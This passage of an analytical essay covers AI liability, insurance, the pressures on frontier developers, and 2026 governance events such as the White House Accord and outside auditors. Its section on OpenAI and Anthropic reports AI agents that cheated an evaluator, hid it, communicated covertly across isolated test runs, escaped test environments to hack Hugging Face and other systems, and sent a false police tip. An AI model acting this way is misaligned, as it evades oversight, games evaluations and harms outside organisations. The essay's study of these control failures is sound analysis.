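Victims might collect far less than $1 trillion, because the company's valuation is mostly a guess about future profits, and those would vanish along with its customers after such an accident. The owners would lose their investment whether or not anyone sued, which gives them a reason for caution that doesn't depend on liability, but they can't lose more than everything they have.

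Weil would make companies pay for near misses. If an AI causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. The amount depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe of $13 trillion, damages for each would need to be about $13 billion, which a large developer could pay. If there are only ten, damages for each would need to be $1.3 trillion, more than the company is worth. Weil accepts this limit and, if near misses turn out to be rare, would consider requiring official approval before release, as the FDA does for drugs.

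Existing American law makes Weil's plan difficult. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages. The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but it exposed only five customer datasets. If the damage came to $10 million, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $90 million. Judges may also consider harm that was likely to happen, which could allow a larger award, but they would need a credible estimate of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

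### What insurers will and won't cover

Many insurers have tried to avoid covering AI. In 2025 insurers including WR Berkley and Great American asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from some business policies. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. Insurers particularly fear that one faulty model could hurt thousands of clients at once. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a failure that caused 10,000 losses at the same time.

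Other insurers have started to sell specialised cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began covering businesses whose chatbots make costly mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, ties its insurance to a set of tests for AI agents. ElevenLabs, a maker of artificial voices, put its agents through these tests and obtained cover in early 2026. Insurance can already change what a company does before a sale, much as boiler inspections did. However, this case concerns voice agents for businesses rather than the riskiest work at a frontier laboratory.

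The largest developers have bought little insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only about one forty-thousandth of a $13 trillion harm. OpenAI had also discussed setting aside investors' money or creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can help with budgeting, but it doesn't bring in an independent party with money at stake who might insist on a safer design. No insurer is widely known to have made a frontier developer delay a model.

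Trout expects this to continue unless governments step in. He thinks insurers could correct many problems in the AI industry. Developers are racing for customers, each pays the full cost of safety research that its competitors can copy, and many founders are probably too optimistic. But ordinary policies exclude the catastrophic risks where pressure from insurers would be most useful, and insurers that compete for a handful of rich clients have a reason to ask few questions.

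Trout proposes a catastrophe insurance mandate that developers could not meet with pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. Ideally, developers would share a single mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. Without competitors, it could fund safety research that rivals would otherwise use for free, and it could charge realistic prices without losing clients. He thinks the scheme would work best if developers were liable regardless of fault.

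A mutual would be owned by the developers it was supposed to discipline. INPO also belonged to the companies it oversaw, but it was backed by a federal regulator. A mutual would also have to price an event with no precedent. If it set the annual chance at 1 in 10,000 when the true figure was 1 in 100, the premium would be a hundredth of what it should be, and the company would have a certificate that made it look safe. Trout's plan also needs a new law, so it doesn't support the view that private insurance will make legislation unnecessary.

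### Customers, staff and shareholders

Public opinion has turned against AI but has done little to reduce its use. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 37 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's spread in daily life. By 2025, 50 per cent were more concerned and only 10 per cent were more excited. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users worldwide in autumn 2025. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, but no leading laboratory did so.

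Customers have had more success when they wanted something specific. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after the government had broken with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. Many people deleted ChatGPT in protest, and Anthropic's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. Within days, OpenAI amended the agreement to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, though it kept the contract.

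But customers don't always press for caution. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users attached to the model's warm manner protested, and the company quickly restored it for subscribers. Later that month, the Raine family filed a lawsuit blaming GPT-4o for their son's death. OpenAI kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026.

Local residents have sometimes had more power than users, because data centres usually need permission from a town or county. Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after people there objected. It said it would look for another site nearby, so the protest changed where the company would build but probably did not affect its models.

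Employees are harder to replace than customers, at least in a field with so few experts. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Jan Leike, a leader of the OpenAI team working on how to control future AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team, but it released former employees from agreements not to criticise the company after journalists revealed those agreements the same month.

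A staff protest at OpenAI weakened the board's oversight of the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He was reinstated within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The employees had several possible motives, including loyalty and a coming sale of shares that could have made many of them rich. The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't keep him out against the opposition of the people whose work gave the company its value.

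Outside shareholders can't force a change of policy at Meta or Alphabet, even if they all agree, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and Google's two founders together hold a majority at Alphabet.

A share listing gives investors more influence over what a company reveals. A company applying to sell shares to the American public, as Anthropic did in 2026, must describe whatever makes the investment speculative or risky. Buyers can sue over an important false statement or omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection for listed companies' forecasts doesn't cover a first public offering. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had a reason to put unwelcome facts in the filing, whereas the lawyers of a company facing an injury claim may prefer that nobody writes such facts down.

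This pressure changed what Anthropic told the public, but securities law doesn't require a company to reduce the risks it describes. Securities law protects people who buy shares, so a danger to everyone else matters under that law mainly if it could also cost shareholders money. A developer that accurately warns investors its models might cause a catastrophe can still sell shares and train new models.

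## 2026: AI companies set their own limits and the government endorses them

By 2026, courts and shareholders had given frontier developers little reason to hold back a dangerous model. The developers still restricted some of their models, each in its own way, and in September the White House endorsed self-regulation in response to a series of safety failures. The events of 2026 are the closest test so far of the third part of the concentration claim, the prediction that companies' internal rules will function as the real regulation.

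### Three ways to restrict a model

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, among them Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The company wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

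Anthropic chose these organisations itself. It discussed the model with American officials but didn't need their permission. A small software company left off the list had nobody to appeal to. At the end of April, however, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed a plan to admit about 70 more organisations, partly on security grounds. Bloomberg had already reported that a few unauthorised people had gained access to the model through an outside contractor's systems.

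Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview off the market is probably the year's best example of a frontier developer giving up sales for safety. The company said at the time that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision. Six weeks earlier, it had rewritten that policy and dropped a promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards, partly because its competitors were pressing ahead. Anthropic's leaders relied on their own judgement and could have decided differently. The restriction also had some commercial advantages, since the model was expensive to run and competitors would find it harder to copy through distillation.

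OpenAI gave access to more people through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which checks the identity of users who say they do defensive security work and gives them a model that refuses fewer questions about attacks. In April the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Wider access is fairer to small companies, but it raises the risk of admitting an impostor. If one approved user in 1,000 is an attacker with convincing false papers, a list of 50 will probably contain none, while a list of 5,000 will contain about five. Anthropic moved some way towards OpenAI's approach in November, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone with strong safeguards and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

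The Chinese company Moonshot was going to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not choose who used the model. Instead, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. British government testers still found Kimi's offensive abilities impressive, and anyone with the weights can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

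### What OpenAI missed

These restrictions apply to models that a company has released or is about to release. They would not have prevented the most serious known failure of the year, the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during internal training and tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the agents communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents used, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

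METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of those 700 apparently joined to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had missed the warning signs in May and, by its own account, noticed the attack only after Hugging Face did. California later included this late detection in its lawsuit.

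*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, some people at OpenAI could detect a problem and challenge a decision, but they lacked the third power that makes up control, the power to make the company act, which would have prevented the harm.

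OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. Meta disclosed an incident too. Anthropic deserves credit for looking, but an inspector could easily miss such cases. If each incident appeared in one record, a random check of 500 records would have had only about a 1.4 per cent chance of including any of the four.

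The government at first responded in private. In early August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government had not published it and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. A company can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen, while the companies at the meeting at least knew what officials had asked for, so even a voluntary framework can favour large companies if it is kept private.

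### The call to slow down

In the first half of September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry had to improve frontier models more slowly. He promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's work. Days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its safety methods, stayed, but he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

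The other leaders mostly agreed with Amodei, at least in public. Sam Altman made the same promise about evaluators on OpenAI's behalf, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work. Others in the industry preferred to focus on better engineering, with independent evaluators acting like financial auditors. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. As Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, a rule like this doesn't settle who decides to shut a model down.

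Agreement on the direction did not lead to an agreement to slow down. A company that slowed alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world much safer, and Amodei himself accepted that democracies felt they had to stay ahead of China. Investors had also paid for years of rapid growth. Competitors who agree to delay their products may also be breaking antitrust law. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that the companies described antitrust law as the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety.

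The leaders of several competing companies had said in public that the pace of development was too fast. In the weeks after Amodei's call, according to Austin, President Trump warned frontier developers that slowing down could expose them to the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that private companies will regulate themselves whatever the government does.

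### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control, for which the companies agreed dates on 3 December:

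| Layer | Task under the Accord | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent them from hacking | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
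| Independent board committee | Receive reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord created no new regulatory requirements and no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory stalled on the same day. The Accord mentions that the government might eventually turn the four layers into law. Amodei, who had asked in June for compulsory testing, told reporters the Accord was only "a start".

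The accord's defenders thought cooperation would work better than rules. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that safety need not conflict with innovation, because it is how an industry earns trust.

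There is a reasonable case for the Accord. It brought together most of the companies at the frontier, including some whose leaders dislike each other intensely, and they agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing. By comparison, the European Union could not fine anyone until a year after its rules for developers took effect. Companies can also correct a voluntary standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. A public promise may have some legal force too, since California is suing OpenAI partly over promises the company allegedly failed to keep.

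The Accord also lets the companies meet regularly to agree on safety standards, which may reduce their fear of antitrust law. Austin compares this to a soft antitrust waiver, but points out that the government could still prosecute cooperation it dislikes, such as an agreement to slow down. The morning after the signing, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson revealed that the agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. Days later, Trump appointed him to the new task force to manage the government's relations with the companies.

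Austin objects mainly that a few executives and officials are making these decisions in private. In a poll she cites, 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Altman, by contrast, has argued that the technology's benefits justify accepting "some bad things happening". Even if he is right about the benefits, a company that sets its own limits also decides how much risk everyone else has to accept.

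Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which is meant to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on FINRA, as Hassabis had proposed in the summer, but Austin doubts that it will get a federal supervisor like FINRA's. The government might still give it some official standing, as Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chairman may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Such permission would constrain the member companies much less than an agency that could overrule them.

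### Deadlines for the auditors

Trump's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on 15 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. One of its stated aims is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). At the meeting, the task force asked the President's science advisers for a report on risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

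The December dates make the Accord easier to check, because a company without an outside auditor on 1 January 2027 will have broken a specific promise. But the pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If an audit takes ten weeks and the model goes on sale after four, the auditor will report six weeks after the release. The company could then still withdraw a closed model, but it could not recall published weights.

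The companies will also choose and presumably pay their auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether an outside checker is independent, meaning that the company neither pays it nor has authority over it. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under legal standards and can lose their licence for a dishonest report. The Accord does more than the chemical industry's early scheme, in which companies assessed themselves. But its auditors, unlike the nuclear industry's inspectors, will not be backed by a regulator that can shut down an unsafe operation.

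Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest a test for a company's claim that it has control. The company should name the person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement began, publish a number that others can measure, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. The December commitments include dates but do not name anyone who can stop a release, and nobody has yet shown that such a power works against a chief executive who wants to go ahead.

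The board committee comes closest, because the Accord tells it to ensure that the company fixes problems. A committee that could fire the chief executive would in principle have real power. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who resist him, and OpenAI's board couldn't keep Altman out after it dismissed him in 2023. An independent committee is most useful where directors can disagree with the chief executive and keep their seats.

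### What an invited evaluator can do

METR's November study of Anthropic shows what outsiders can achieve when a company gives them access. Anthropic shared internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

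An outsider working from public information could not have produced this estimate with the same confidence. METR also contradicted the company that had invited it, a good sign of its independence. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's report may have influenced the announcement, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

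However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would be valuable to any competitor. The redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and that the company being examined decided what to withhold. A public inspector could at least judge whether each redaction was necessary, as a court does when a company asks it to keep a document secret.

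METR could not order Anthropic to do anything. Its finding also makes slow reviews more worrying, because if progress has doubled in speed, models will advance as far during a three-month review as they used to in six months. The employee-level access that Amodei and Altman promised in September would help evaluators keep up by letting them follow a model through training instead of waiting for the finished product. But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, most easily when an evaluator is about to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

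In the United States, a company's chief executive can stop a model's release, and perhaps a determined board can too, but no auditor, evaluator or industry body has that power. The federal government has no general power to license frontier models, but in 2026 it repeatedly pressured their developers in other ways.

### The government's informal power

The clearest case began in February, when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries.

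Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, pending a final judgment. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

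Anthropic kept its limits even against a customer as powerful as the Pentagon, but OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract almost immediately. One company's limits can change who supplies a technology without restricting how the buyer uses it. A law on military AI would have bound every supplier and the Pentagon itself.

Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. A model under test had also submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In October the government's task force told all AI companies to report such incidents and repair any harm, and warned that the process was "not optional". *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls this a striking claim of federal authority,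 only weeks after Trump had endorsed a voluntary system.

A duty to report incidents is sensible, and a company that had just signed the Accord would find it awkward to refuse. The government can also put pressure on a company through contracts, investigations and export controls, which it had used in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. These powers can take effect within days, while a lawsuit may take years. But they depend on what officials want at the time. In the same year, the government punished Anthropic for keeping a limit, threatened companies that might slow down, and ordered all of them to be more open about accidents.

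The government might also acquire a financial interest in the companies. Altman has suggested giving it 5 per cent of OpenAI through a public wealth fund. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September, the stake would be worth $70 billion. If blocking a dangerous model then reduced the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion.

In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Their models had found weaknesses in methods that protect data, and the companies had told the government. The agency reportedly wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The White House said on 3 December that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according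 to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The request may have been wise, since publishing such a weakness before a replacement was ready could expose bank accounts and private messages. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries. The public could not judge between these positions, because it had seen neither the findings nor the agency's reasons. On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.
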